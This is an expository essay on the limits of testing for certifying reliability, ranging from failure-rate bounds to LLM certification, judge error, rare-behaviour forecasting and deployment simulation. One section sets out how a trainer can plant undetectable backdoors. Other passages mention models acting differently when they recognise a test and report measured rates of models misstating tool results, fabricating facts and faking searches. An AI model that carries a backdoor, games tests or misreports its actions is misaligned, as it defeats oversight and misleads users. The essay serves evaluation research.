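If $n$ independent runs produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about $3/n$, because $-\ln 0.05\approx3.0$. At that confidence level, 300 clean runs put the rate below about 1%, and a bound of one in a million takes about 3 million clean runs.

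If some runs fail, the tester can use the Clopper-Pearson interval, which dates from 1934. For $k$ failures in $n$ runs, its ends $p_{\rm lo}$ and $p_{\rm hi}$ satisfy

$$\sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom{n}{j}p_{\rm lo}^{\,j}(1-p_{\rm lo})^{n-j}=0.025,\qquad \sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}p_{\rm hi}^{\,j}(1-p_{\rm hi})^{n-j}=0.025$$

Two failures in 300 runs give a 95% interval from 0.08% to 2.4%. With no failures, the upper end is about $3.7/n$ instead of $3/n$, because the two-sided interval splits the 5% error probability between its two ends.

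Neither formula depends on the distance between settings, how smoothly the output varies, or how the system works, so the bounds apply to a language model as well as to a glacier code. They require a correct grader and independent draws from the distribution named in the claim. Ten runs on each of 300 prompts are not 3,000 independent draws, because runs on the same prompt tend to agree. If each prompt always gave the same result, the 3,000 runs would provide only as much information as 300 independent draws. If a tester picks prompts by hand, there is no defined distribution that the claim could describe.

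### Why testing cannot show very high reliability

*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) argued that no available method could show that complex software meets the strictest safety requirements. The paper's immediate trigger was a requirement of fewer than $10^{-9}$ failures per hour for some safety-critical systems, according to *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011). By the rule of three, showing this would take 3 billion failure-free hours, which is about 342,000 years for one copy of the system or 342 years for a thousand copies running in parallel.

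A Bayesian calculation is no more encouraging. If an engineer starts with no opinion about the failure rate (formally, a uniform prior) and then sees $t$ hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another $s$ hours is

$$\frac{t}{t+s}$$

Ten clean years therefore give only even odds of ten more.

Engineers have other kinds of evidence, but each has a similar limit. They can extrapolate from how the failure rate falls as they remove bugs, but the latest part of that trend rests on very few failures, and the latest repair may have introduced a new bug. They can also have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the output that most versions agree on. If each version failed independently on one input in 10,000, two would fail together on only about three inputs in 100 million. But in a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 separately written programs failed together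 far more often than independence would predict, apparently because different programmers find the same inputs hard. Showing that the versions fail independently, to the level required, would take about as many tests as showing that the whole system is reliable. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining several kinds of evidence would raise the reliability engineers could justify, but not to the level required.

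AI testers have one advantage in that their runs can be very cheap. If a short prompt and its automatic grading cost one cent, 3 million runs cost $30,000, so a bound of one in a million is affordable. That bound may still be too high, since a service that handles a billion requests a day would produce 1,000 failures a day at that rate. Long agentic tasks are much more expensive, and at $10 each, the same test would cost $30 million.

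### Covering a whole space

To claim that no setting fails, a tester needs a limit on how much the output can change between runs. Let each of $d$ parameters range from 0 to 1, and define the distance between two settings as the largest difference in any one parameter. Assume that the output changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. A run then determines the output to within $e$ at every setting up to $e/L$ away, which is a cube with sides of length $2e/L$. The number of such cubes needed to fill the space is about

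$$N=\left(\frac{L}{2e}\right)^{d}$$

With $L=1$ and $e=0.05$, covering the space requires testing every combination of ten values of each parameter, which takes 1,000 runs for three parameters and $10^{20}$ for twenty. If every run clears the failure threshold by more than $e$, no setting in the space fails.

A better choice of runs would not reduce this number in the worst case. With fewer runs, the total volume of the cubes is below 1, so at least one setting lies outside all of them. A function with the same limit $L$ could dip by more than $e$ there without changing the result of any run. Emulators need far fewer runs only because they rely on further assumptions about the code.

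Runs cannot supply the value of $L$ either, because they can give a lower bound on it but never an upper bound. An engineer can sometimes derive an upper bound from a code's equations, but none exists where the output jumps. In a language model's prompt, changing one token, the smallest possible edit, can turn a pass into a failure. In the worst case, each run therefore covers only its own prompt, and a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has $10^{100}$ possible prompts of 20 tokens.

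### Certifying from a margin and a diameter

Lucas, Owhadi and Ortiz (2008), in *Rigorous Verification, Validation, Uncertainty Quantification and Certification through Concentration-of-Measure Inequalities*, bound a failure rate in a way that can need far fewer runs than direct testing. They use two numbers. The margin $M$ is the average performance minus the level below which the system fails. The diameter $D$ measures how far the parameters can move the output:

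$$D^2=\sum_{k}D_k^2$$

where $D_k$ is the largest change that parameter $k$ can cause by itself, whatever values the others have. If the parameters vary independently, McDiarmid's inequality gives

$$P(\text{failure})\le e^{-2M^2/D^2}$$

The engineer needs to know only the range of each parameter, not how likely each value is. A ratio $M/D$ of 1.52 certifies a failure rate of 1%, and a ratio of 2.63 certifies one in a million. Certifying a rate 10,000 times lower therefore takes only 73% more margin, whereas direct testing would take 10,000 times as many runs.

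The method works because many small, independent effects mostly cancel. If 100 parameters can each change the output by 0.1, then $D=1$, and a margin of 2.63 certifies a failure probability of at most one in a million, although all the parameters together could move the output by 10. If instead three parameters can each change the output by 1, then $D=1.73$ and the required margin is 4.55. But the output cannot move by more than 3 in total, so a margin of 3 would already rule out failure.

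Wallstrom (2013), in *On the application of McDiarmid's inequality to complex systems*, turned this observation into a general condition. For a failure rate $\epsilon$, and an average midway between the output's extremes, the inequality improves on the plain range of the output only if

$$n_{\rm eff}=\frac{\left(\sum_k D_k\right)^2}{\sum_k D_k^2}>2\ln\frac{1}{\epsilon}$$

Here $n_{\rm eff}$ is the effective number of parameters. To certify a probability of one in a million, it must exceed 27.6, but it was often only three or four in the computational examples Wallstrom considered. The inequality is of no use when a few parameters dominate, which is also when emulators work well.

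The harder step is finding $D$. Each $D_k$ is a maximum over the whole parameter space, and Lucas and colleagues stress that slopes at one point are not enough to determine it. A search gives only the largest change found, so if it misses a narrow spike, $D$ comes out too small and the certificate is wrong. Although the bound allows some settings to fail, it depends on a claim about every setting, and the covering argument shows that establishing such a claim can take many runs when the function is rough. *Hypothesis Testing for Validation and Certification* (2013) develops tests with guaranteed error rates, but its main results assume that an upper limit on the diameter is already known.

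Lucas and colleagues tried the method on a simulated ring of 256 beads that collapses inwards and crumples. The uncertain parameters were the bending stiffnesses of different parts of the ring. A gradient-based search and a genetic algorithm found almost the same diameter, which is encouraging but does not prove that both found the true maximum. The bound could also greatly overestimate the failure probability. To allow for an imperfect model, the researchers add a second diameter for the difference between the model and the real system. When they used a 768-bead ring as the real system, the second diameter was much larger than the first, because the 256-bead ring could not reproduce the fine crumpling.

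*Optimal Uncertainty Quantification* (2010) shows that inequalities of this kind do not give the tightest possible bounds. It instead calculates the highest and lowest failure probabilities consistent with all the engineer's assumptions. If the acceptable failure rate lies between them, the verdict is "cannot decide".

The method gives only a weak bound for individual answers from a language model. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, $M$ is at most 1. If even one part of the prompt can turn a pass into a failure, $D$ is at least 1, so the bound on the failure probability is at least $e^{-2}$, or 13.5%, even for a model that fails once in a billion prompts. If 100 independent parts could each do so, the bound would be at least 98%.

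An average over $n$ independent tasks is much easier to bound. One task can change the average by at most $1/n$, so $D=1/\sqrt{n}$ and no search is necessary. McDiarmid's inequality then reduces to Hoeffding's, an older bound for random sampling. Lucas and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate how many clean tests would be needed without a model. With the permitted chance of error set equal to the failure rate, they get 23,025 tests for a failure rate of 1% and 6.9 trillion for one in a million. These figures overstate the number of tests needed, because Hoeffding's inequality doesn't account for how little the number of failures varies when failures are rare. The formula for a clean sample gives 459 and 13.8 million at the same confidence levels.

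### Certifying a setting from its residual

With some simulation codes, an engineer can certify a setting without running the full code there. The idea is the same as bounding the error in a guess for $\sqrt2$ without knowing the exact value. The square of 1.41 is 1.9881, which misses 2 by 0.0119, called the guess's residual. Since $2-1.41^2=(\sqrt2-1.41)(\sqrt2+1.41)$ and the second factor is more than 2.82, the guess is off by less than $0.0119/2.82$, or about 0.0042.

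Reduced-basis methods apply this to large simulations. Suppose the code solves $A(\mu)u=f(\mu)$, where $\mu$ is the setting and $u$ may have a million components. The engineer solves the full problem at a few settings and stores the solutions. At a new setting, the method finds a combination $\tilde u$ of the stored solutions that nearly satisfies the equations, and computes the residual $r=f(\mu)-A(\mu)\tilde u$. Since $A(\mu)(u-\tilde u)=r$, the error satisfies

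$$\|u-\tilde u\|\le\frac{\|r\|}{\alpha(\mu)}$$

where $\alpha(\mu)$ is the smallest factor by which $A(\mu)$ stretches any vector. The engineer computes this bound at thousands of settings, makes a full run where it is largest, and repeats until the bound is small everywhere they have looked. Smoothness affects how many full runs this takes, but the bound at any given setting is valid without it.

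To use this method, the engineer needs a reliable lower limit on $\alpha(\mu)$. Near a resonance, $\alpha(\mu)$ approaches zero and the bound becomes too large to be useful. Nonlinear equations are harder to treat. The bound also applies to the distance from the code's full solution, which may differ from what happens in nature.

Testers usually have no equation into which they can substitute an AI system's answer to check it. Some answers can be checked directly, such as a formal proof that a program can verify line by line, but the check certifies only the answer already produced and does not show that the next one will pass.

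### Certificates for language models

Verifiers for small neural networks can bound the output over a whole region of inputs. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) argues that these methods are unsuitable for language models because they do not scale, lose too much precision and need access to the weights. The paper also considers some failures inevitable in such a large input space, so it certifies a probability instead.

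Lumos is a programming language for specifying a distribution of prompts. The tester describes possible scenarios as a graph, and the program turns randomly chosen parts of the graph into prompts. In one example, each node is a harmful question and the edges connect related questions, so a random path through the graph becomes a conversation of several turns. The draws are independent, so the tester can compute a Clopper-Pearson interval. With this method, Chaudhary and colleagues showed that Qwen-VL, a model that takes images as well as text, responds safely at most 10% of the time in a set of driving scenarios with right turns in the rain.

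*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) removes the sampling error for each prompt. Its program reads the model's next-token probabilities and explores possible answers, always expanding the most probable unfinished one. Suppose it has found acceptable answers with a total probability of 0.60 and unacceptable ones with a total of 0.15. The probability of an acceptable answer must then lie between 0.60 and 0.85, whatever the unexplored answers contain. *BEAVER* defines a prompt as risky if this probability is below 0.9, so this prompt is already known to be risky.

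BEAVER was tested on five models with published weights, using 300 prompts for each of three tasks. For Llama 3.3 70B on toxicity, it classified 279 prompts as risky, one as safe and 20 as undecided. A sampling program classified only 34 as risky while using more than four times as much computation. But that program also had to be certain of each classification, by adding up the exact probabilities of the answers it drew. An ordinary statistical test is much less demanding. If four of five sampled answers are toxic, the Clopper-Pearson interval for the toxic share starts at 28%, well above the 10% that makes a prompt risky.

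Wadhwa and colleagues move from single prompts to a distribution by counting the risky prompts in a random sample and computing a Clopper-Pearson interval for their share. The privacy task tests whether a model reveals email addresses from a leaked collection when given adversarial instructions. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the prompts in that distribution are risky for every model tested. The experiments limited answers to 16 or 32 tokens, and the computation needed grows with length, so the method is far from practical for an agent that writes thousands of tokens.

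### When the grader makes mistakes

These certificates take the grader's verdicts as correct, but testers often use a second language model as a judge. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, correct for the judge's mistakes using a small set of answers that people have also labelled. Let $t$ be the share of real failures that the judge flags and $f$ the share of good answers that it flags wrongly. A model whose true failure rate is exactly the permitted rate $\alpha$ will have a flagged share of

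$$\alpha'=f+(t-f)\alpha$$

The test certifies the model only if the flagged share is clearly below $\alpha'$, allowing for uncertainty in $t$ and $f$.

This method works much better for frequent failures than for rare ones. Suppose the judge flags 90% of failures ($t=0.9$) and 5% of correct answers ($f=0.05$), and the permitted failure rate is 1%. The judge would flag 5.85% of answers from a model at the limit and 5% from a flawless model. With 100 human labels, the standard error of $f$ is about 2.2 percentage points, far more than the 0.85-point gap between the two models. To pass, a model would need a flagged share below about 2.2%, so even the flawless model would usually fail. It would need roughly 2,200 human labels to have an even chance of passing, whereas 300 human-labelled answers with no failures would certify the 1% rate without a judge. Feng and colleagues' main illustration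 uses a permitted failure rate of 25%, where a good judge helps considerably.

Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, certify the judge itself. They fine-tune an existing safety judge and bound its error rate on new answers using the same data that trained it. Normally a good score on training data proves little, because a flexible model can fit the data by chance. But if the fine-tuning changes can be written in $b$ bits, there are at most $2^b$ possible judges, which limits how well one of them could fit by luck. The simplest bound of this type holds with 95% confidence:

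$$\text{true error}\le\text{training error}+\sqrt{\frac{b\ln2+\ln20}{2n}}$$

Lamb and colleagues use a tighter version and compress the changes, in one case to 80 bits. For 80 bits, the simple formula adds 19 percentage points with 792 examples and about one point with 300,000. Ordinary fine-tuning produced changes of at least 800,000 bits, for which the formula adds at least 96 points even with the larger dataset. On that dataset, BeaverTails, the five compressed judges had certified error rates of at most 17% to 23%, and compression raised their measured error by 2 to 7 points. A judge with an error rate close to those limits could not help to certify a failure rate of 1%.

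### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

A sample with no failures still contains information about how close the model came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure this with the elicitation probability, the chance that a given prompt produces the unwanted behaviour if the model answers it repeatedly. Many prompts that seem harmless after one answer have a small but nonzero probability. The researchers convert each probability $p$ into a score,

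$$\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$$

and use extreme value theory, the statistics of largest values. Under fairly general conditions, the highest scores in a sample rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the sample size. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it.

For example, suppose the line gives a probability of one in a million for the worst prompt in 100 and one in 10,000 for the worst in 1,000. Then $-\ln p$ falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. It falls by a third again with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts, so the probability is about 0.2% for the worst prompt in 10,000 and 1.7% for the worst in 100,000.

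The main tests used requests for information about 19 dangerous substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts, the researchers forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and were too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores, were too low 72% of the time. If 500,000 prompts each have only a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is still over 99%.

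This kind of forecast has no guaranteed error rate. It assumes that the straight line continues beyond the data, and ten points are only a weak check of that. Tests covered only deployments up to about a thousand times larger than the sample, because larger ones were too expensive to simulate.

Estimating a single small probability is also expensive. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) combines methods for steering a model with older methods for estimating rare events. A classic example of the latter is importance sampling. The tester draws answers $o_i$ from an altered model $Q$ that misbehaves more often, and then corrects for the alteration:

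$$\hat p=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1[o_i\text{ is harmful}]\,\frac{P(o_i)}{Q(o_i)}$$

where $P(o_i)$ is the original model's probability of giving that answer. If the altered model almost never produces some kind of harmful answer that the original can give, the estimate will usually be too low, with no sign of a problem. Searching for a bad answer is a different task, since, as *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out, finding one failure does not reveal how probable it is.

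The certificates and the forecast each cover a particular distribution:

| Method | Distribution | What it supports | What voids it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chaudhary and colleagues | Prompts generated by a written program | An interval for the rate of acceptable answers, usually at 95% confidence | A changed model, or users whose prompts differ from the program's |
| Wadhwa and colleagues | All answers to one prompt, then a random sample of prompts | Certain bounds for each prompt and a 95% interval for the share that are risky | New weights, a temperature other than 1, longer answers or a different grader |
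| Feng and colleagues | Answers drawn in the same way for human and judge labelling | About a 5% chance of certifying a model that fails too often | Very few human labels, very rare failures, or choosing the judge on the same labels |
| Lamb and colleagues | Prompts and answers from one fixed system | An upper limit on the judge's error rate at 95% confidence | A change to the judged model, its sampling settings, its system prompt or the mix of prompts |
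| Jones and colleagues | Test and deployment prompts of the same kind | A forecast of the worst prompts, with no guarantee | Users who adapt their prompts to the model, or a tail that departs from the fitted line |

All five methods also assume that the system behaves the same way in tests as in use, which may not hold if it can recognise a test.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that a dishonest trainer can plant some failures that testing cannot find. In its example, a bank pays another company to train a classifier for loan applications, and the company adds a backdoor and keeps a secret key. Anyone with the key can slightly alter any application, perhaps only in the last digits of the loan amount, so that the classifier approves it. To anyone without the key, the classifier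 appears normal.

One construction works for any classifier and uses digital signatures, which a program can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The altered classifier gives the original answer unless the input contains a valid signature. A tester who can only submit inputs would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the two versions differ. The proof assumes that no algorithm can forge signatures in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some power of the size of the problem.

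A second type of backdoor remains hidden even from a tester who has the weights and the training data. The trainer follows the prescribed training method and tampers only with its random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for two simple kinds of model, random Fourier features and networks with one hidden layer. The proofs assume that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) and about finding a hidden cluster in a random graph have no efficient solution. Cryptographers widely believe such assumptions, but nobody has proved them. The proofs do not cover the much deeper networks behind language models.

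Bounds on failure rates still hold under the theorem. Inputs that trigger the backdoor almost never occur in the ordinary distribution, so 300 clean runs still show that the failure rate there is below 1%. But the tester cannot certify that no input fails. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a classifier that can be made to fail by slightly altering any input can be indistinguishable, by any efficient test, from one without this weakness. A person with the key chooses the input deliberately, so its rarity in the bank's normal business offers no protection.

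The bank could try to disable a backdoor without detecting it. Further training may not help, because the signature-based backdoor can survive it. Adding random noise to each input before classification can work if the bank knows how large the alterations might be, but if the company knows about the noise, it can design the backdoor to withstand it. The bank could also demand a mathematical proof that the company ran the agreed training program with properly random numbers. Producing that proof takes considerably more computation than the training, and this approach is much harder to apply when the bank also relies on the company to choose the training method.

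## Estimating the gap between a model and reality

Certifying what a code will output does not show how close that output is to nature. Statisticians use the term model discrepancy for the difference between the two that remains when the code's parameters have their best values. *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models* (Kennedy and O'Hagan, 2001) introduced the standard way to estimate it.

### Kennedy and O'Hagan's framework

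Kennedy and O'Hagan treat each measurement as a sum:

$$z_i=\rho\,\eta(x_i,\theta)+\delta(x_i)+\varepsilon_i$$

Here $z_i$ is a measurement under conditions $x_i$, such as the speed of a glacier at a known place and date. The term $\eta(x_i,\theta)$ is the code's output for the same conditions, with its parameters at their best values $\theta$. The factor $\rho$ allows for output that is too high or too low by a constant proportion. The discrepancy $\delta(x)$ can vary with the conditions, and $\varepsilon_i$ is measurement error, which averages zero. Sung and Tuo note in *A review on computer model calibration* that most later work fixes $\rho$ at 1.

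Nobody knows the function $\delta$ in advance, so Kennedy and O'Hagan model it as a Gaussian process, the kind of random function that emulators also use. The analyst fits the model to the measurements and to a set of code runs at various combinations of conditions and parameter values. The analyst also supplies priors, which are probability distributions describing what they believed about the parameters, the discrepancy and the noise before seeing the measurements.

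The method produces an updated (posterior) distribution for the parameters. It also predicts reality under any conditions $x$ by adding an estimated correction to the code's output. The prediction's error bar includes all these uncertainties. Before this, users typically adjusted the parameters ad hoc and then predicted with the fitted values. Kennedy and O'Hagan demonstrated their method on data from a radiation release at Tomsk in Russia and on a simulated nuclear accident.

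Discrepancy and measurement error both separate the measurements from the code's output, but they leave different patterns. Discrepancies under similar conditions resemble each other, while measurement errors are unrelated. The differences between the measurements and the code's output therefore have covariance

$$\tau K+\sigma^2 I$$

where $\tau$ is the variance of the discrepancy, $K$ contains the correlations between discrepancies under different conditions, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the measurement error and $I$ is the identity matrix. Repeated measurements make the two easier to separate. mogp-emulator's *Discussion* of how to assess model discrepancy, part of the documentation for a software package, has an example from spot welding with ten measurements at each of 12 settings. Repeats at one setting share the same discrepancy, so the scatter among them comes from measurement error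 alone.

### The simple machine

Separating the discrepancy from the parameters is much harder. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014), in *Learning about Physical Parameters*, show this with an imaginary machine that turns effort $x$ into work. The analyst's model is a straight line, $\eta(x,\beta)=\beta x$, where $\beta$ is the machine's efficiency when there are no losses. The real machine loses some work to friction and follows a curve:

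$$\zeta(x)=\frac{0.65x}{1+0.05x}$$

The true value of $\beta$ is 0.65, the slope of this curve at zero effort. In a talk on the same example, *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, O'Hagan (2014) gave the estimates an analyst would get by fitting the line without a discrepancy term. Standard deviations are in brackets.

| Number of measurements | Effort from 0.1 to 2 | Effort from 0.1 to 4 | Effort from 2 to 6 |
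|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.533 (0.023) |
| 31 | 0.656 (0.038) | 0.570 (0.017) | 0.529 (0.011) |
| 91 | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.528 (0.007) |
| Unlimited | 0.605 (0) | 0.565 (0) | 0.529 (0) |

More data make the analyst more confident in a wrong answer. In the middle column, the true value is three standard deviations from the estimate with 11 measurements and more than six with 91. The one estimate close to 0.65 is luck, since further measurements over the same range lower it to 0.605. The answer also depends on which levels of effort the analyst measured at, because the fitted slope is a weighted average of work divided by effort, and that ratio falls as effort rises. Plotting the data might not reveal the problem, because the curve in the machine's output is visible only with a lot of data.

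A code can also predict well with wrong parameters. In O'Hagan's second example, an object in a hot medium warms up and then cools as the medium cools. The true initial heating rate is 10 and the true peak temperature is 12.17. The model fitted to 91 measurements from early in the warming gave a heating rate of 10.57 and a peak of 19.42. When the same number of measurements was spread over a period four times as long, the fitted model gave a much more accurate peak, 11.85, but a less accurate heating rate, 12.77.

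### Why data cannot separate parameters from discrepancy

Adding a discrepancy term to the simple machine solves part of the problem. With a Gaussian process centred on zero, the posterior for $\beta$ is much wider and no longer narrows around a wrong value, but it still misses 0.65. Predictions within the range of the data are good and improve with more measurements there, but those measurements do not improve predictions outside the range.

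The posterior misses because every value of $\beta$ can fit the data perfectly. For any choice, the discrepancy

$$\delta(x)=\zeta(x)-\beta x$$

makes up the difference. At an effort of 4, the machine produces 2.17 units of work. A slope of 0.65 with a discrepancy of −0.43 gives that figure, and so does a slope of 0.5 with a discrepancy of 0.17. Unlimited measurements would reveal the sum exactly but not its two parts.

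The choice between them therefore depends on the prior. A Gaussian process prior centred on zero makes small corrections more probable than large ones. With a slope of 0.565, the correction stays within 0.1 at every effort from 0 to 4, whereas the true slope needs a correction more than four times that size. An analyst using this prior will therefore tend to prefer the wrong slope.

Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan recovered the true value only when they gave the Gaussian process realistic information about friction. They required the discrepancy to be zero and flat at zero effort, and to be falling at efforts of 0.5 and 1.5. The slope of the real curve at zero effort is $\beta+\delta'(0)$. Flatness means that $\delta'(0)=0$, so this slope equals $\beta$, and the analyst can estimate $\beta$ from measurements at low effort. The analyst knows from physics, not from the measurements, that friction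 losses vanish at low effort.

### Other remedies

*Learning model discrepancy* (Gardner, Rogers and colleagues, 2021) describes the same problem in engineering. A flexible discrepancy term compensates for bad parameter values, which then look as probable as good ones. An analyst who has measured the parameters separately can use a narrower prior, but such knowledge is often hard to get.

Gardner and colleagues instead split the work in two. They first use history matching, which discards parameter values whose output is implausibly far from the measurements, and then fit the discrepancy using the values that remain. For one measurement $z$, the implausibility of $\theta$ is

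$$I(\theta)=\frac{(z-\mathrm{E}[\eta(\theta)])^2}{V}$$

where $V$ adds up the variances from the emulator, the discrepancy and the measurement error. The second step can no longer distort the parameters, but the analyst still has to say in advance how large the discrepancy might be. Suppose that someone studying the simple machine allows a combined standard deviation of 0.1 for everything in $V$ and discards any value that is off by more than three standard deviations. They will discard the true slope, because its prediction at an effort of 4 is off by 0.43.

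Another approach changes the definition of the best parameters. *General Bayesian L2 calibration of mathematical models* (2021) starts from the premise that no parameter values make the model exact, so calibration should bring it as close to the real system as possible. In $L^2$ calibration, the target is

$$\theta^*=\arg\min_\theta\int\left(\zeta(x)-\eta(x,\theta)\right)^2dx$$

Data can reveal this value. For the simple machine with efforts from 0.1 to 4, it is 0.565, the same number O'Hagan counts as wrong. It is the right target for making good straight-line predictions over that range, but not for learning the machine's efficiency without friction.

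Whichever remedy they choose, analysts need measurements of reality on the same scale as the code's output, taken under conditions similar to those in which the code will be used. The code must stay the same between calibration and use. To learn the parameters or predict outside the data, analysts must also know something about the shape of the discrepancy.

### A language model in place of the code

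In this comparison, the AI system corresponds to the code and correct answers correspond to nature. The conditions $x$ are the question, and the discrepancy is the difference between the system's answer and the correct one. The confounding of parameters and discrepancy matters less for an AI system. O'Hagan distinguishes physical parameters, whose true values people want to know, from tuning parameters, which modellers adjust only to improve the fit. A language model's weights and temperature are tuning parameters, so a tester who only wants to predict errors within the tested range does not need their true values.

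These requirements are harder to meet with language models. Most of their answers are text, so a tester can't subtract one from another as with numbers. Answer keys exist mainly for questions with short, checkable answers, but users also ask for advice and plans. A tester who holds a model's weights can keep it fixed, but a provider can change a model it serves over the internet. Nobody has a theory of how a language model's errors vary from one question to the next.

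Simulated surveys avoid several of these difficulties. A researcher gives a language model descriptions of imaginary people, asks it to answer survey questions as they would, and uses the results in place of a real survey. The reality to compare against is the share of real people who would choose each answer. Researchers can measure this by surveying people, and can compare it directly with the share of simulated answers. No expert has to decide which answer is right, because the model is predicting people's own answers.

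Lin, Wang and Iyengar (2025), in *Model-Free Assessment of Simulator Fidelity via Quantile Curves*, also do not need prior knowledge of the discrepancy's shape. They estimate how large discrepancies are across a population of questions rather than predicting the discrepancy for a particular question. They used 235 questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, and scaled the answers from −1 to 1. Each of four language models gave 200 simulated answers per question, and the human samples usually had 450 to 500 answers.

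For each question, the researchers computed a confidence interval for the human average and recorded the largest squared difference from the simulated average that the interval allowed. For example, if the human average lies between 0.02 and 0.18 and the simulated average is 0.30, the recorded figure is $(0.30-0.02)^2\approx0.078$. They then sorted the 235 figures. Some intervals miss the true average, so a limit meant to cover a share $\tau$ of new questions has to come from a higher point in the sorted list:

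$$\bar\gamma\tau+(1-\bar\gamma)$$

where $\bar\gamma$ is the average confidence level of the intervals, here about 0.87. To cover 90% of questions, the researchers would read off the figure that 91.3% of the recorded ones do not exceed. That rule is exact only for a very large number of questions. With 235, the strict guarantee needs a further adjustment and still gives up about 10.5 percentage points of coverage, so a nominal 90% becomes 79.5%.

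GPT-4o had the most consistent results, with GPT-5 mini close behind. Llama 3.3 and Qwen 3 had much larger discrepancies on their worst questions. All four did better than uniformly random answers on more than 80% of questions. A simple method that predicted each answer from human answers to similar questions also did well over most of the range. The guarantee applies only to new questions from the same population and to the same language model with the same settings, so it doesn't extend from the 235 questions about values to a customer's question about an unfamiliar product.

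Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, express the gap between a language model's simulated survey answers and human answers as a sample size. Generating more simulated answers narrows the error bar around the language model's average, which may differ from the human average. In their example, 40% of people would answer yes to a question, but the language model answers yes 60% of the time. With about 18 or more simulated answers, the error bar is too narrow to include the human figure, and with six or fewer it is too wide to be useful.

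Huang and colleagues choose the number of simulated answers, $k$, using questions that people have already answered. For each question, they build an interval from $k$ simulated answers, widen it by a fixed factor, and check whether it misses the human average. For a target of 95% coverage, they pick the largest $k$ such that it and every smaller number give intervals that miss on at most 2.5% of questions. The limit is half of 5% because the human averages are also estimates. With $m$ questions, the guaranteed coverage is below the target by about $\sqrt{2/m}$, which is 10 percentage points for 200 questions.

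The chosen $k$ means that querying the language model is like asking one of $k$ real people, who were picked at random from the population. A million queries would reveal those $k$ people's opinions very precisely, but not the population's. The average of $n$ real answers to an evenly split question has a standard error of $0.5/\sqrt n$. A language model with a typical error of 5 percentage points on such questions is therefore about as informative as 100 respondents, and one with a typical error of 20 points is equivalent to about six. In tests on social opinions and school exam questions, $k$ varied considerably between language models and between subjects.

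### Forecasting behaviour in deployment

The comparison can also treat the evaluation suite as the code and deployment as nature. A common scale is easier to find here, because testers can count how often a defined behaviour occurs in both tests and deployment. The other requirements depend on how closely the tests resemble real use. Hand-written tests often don't resemble it closely, and a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

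In December 2025, OpenAI researchers described an alternative they called production evaluations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) then compared forecasts from a version of this method with what happened after release. They took users' conversations with the previous model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next response. A language model grader counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these responses and, after release, in real conversations with the new model.

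The study covered four releases in OpenAI's GPT-5 series and about 1.3 million conversations. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the outcomes, although they had improved the method after the model's release. The table gives some of the results, in cases per 100,000 responses.

| Behaviour | Rate for the previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
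| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something, was too low by a factor of 21. Most forecasts were much closer. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, with the worst errors roughly ten times that. It adds that the method cannot be expected to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

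The forecasts were not clearly more accurate than assuming that nothing would change. They were better for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but their average score was no better ($p=0.66$). Williams and colleagues also compared them with forecasts based on OpenAI's existing test prompts, which come from conversations where earlier models had misbehaved. The new forecasts were better for six of the nine behaviours that both covered ($p=0.047$). But that result includes corrections made after the researchers had seen the outcomes, and they do not count it as confirmatory. With the forecasts registered before release, $p$ was 0.13.

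The method looks better for behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Across three releases, it correctly predicted the direction of these changes in 12 of 13 cases, while the existing test prompts did so in seven. For GPT-5.4, it was more accurate than assuming no change in eight of 11 cases. The second comparison is lenient because it leaves out the behaviours for which "no change" was nearly right, and a tester does not know before release which those are.

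After release, the researchers also separated two sources of the discrepancy by having GPT-5.4 respond to its own users' conversations in the simulated set-up. These responses differed from the real ones because of the set-up, and from the original forecast because of changes in what users asked. Most of the largest errors came from the set-up. Without the set-up errors, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a difference, since fixed, between the software that generated the simulated responses and the software serving real users. A glaciologist cannot run this experiment, because nobody can put the real glacier inside the simulation.

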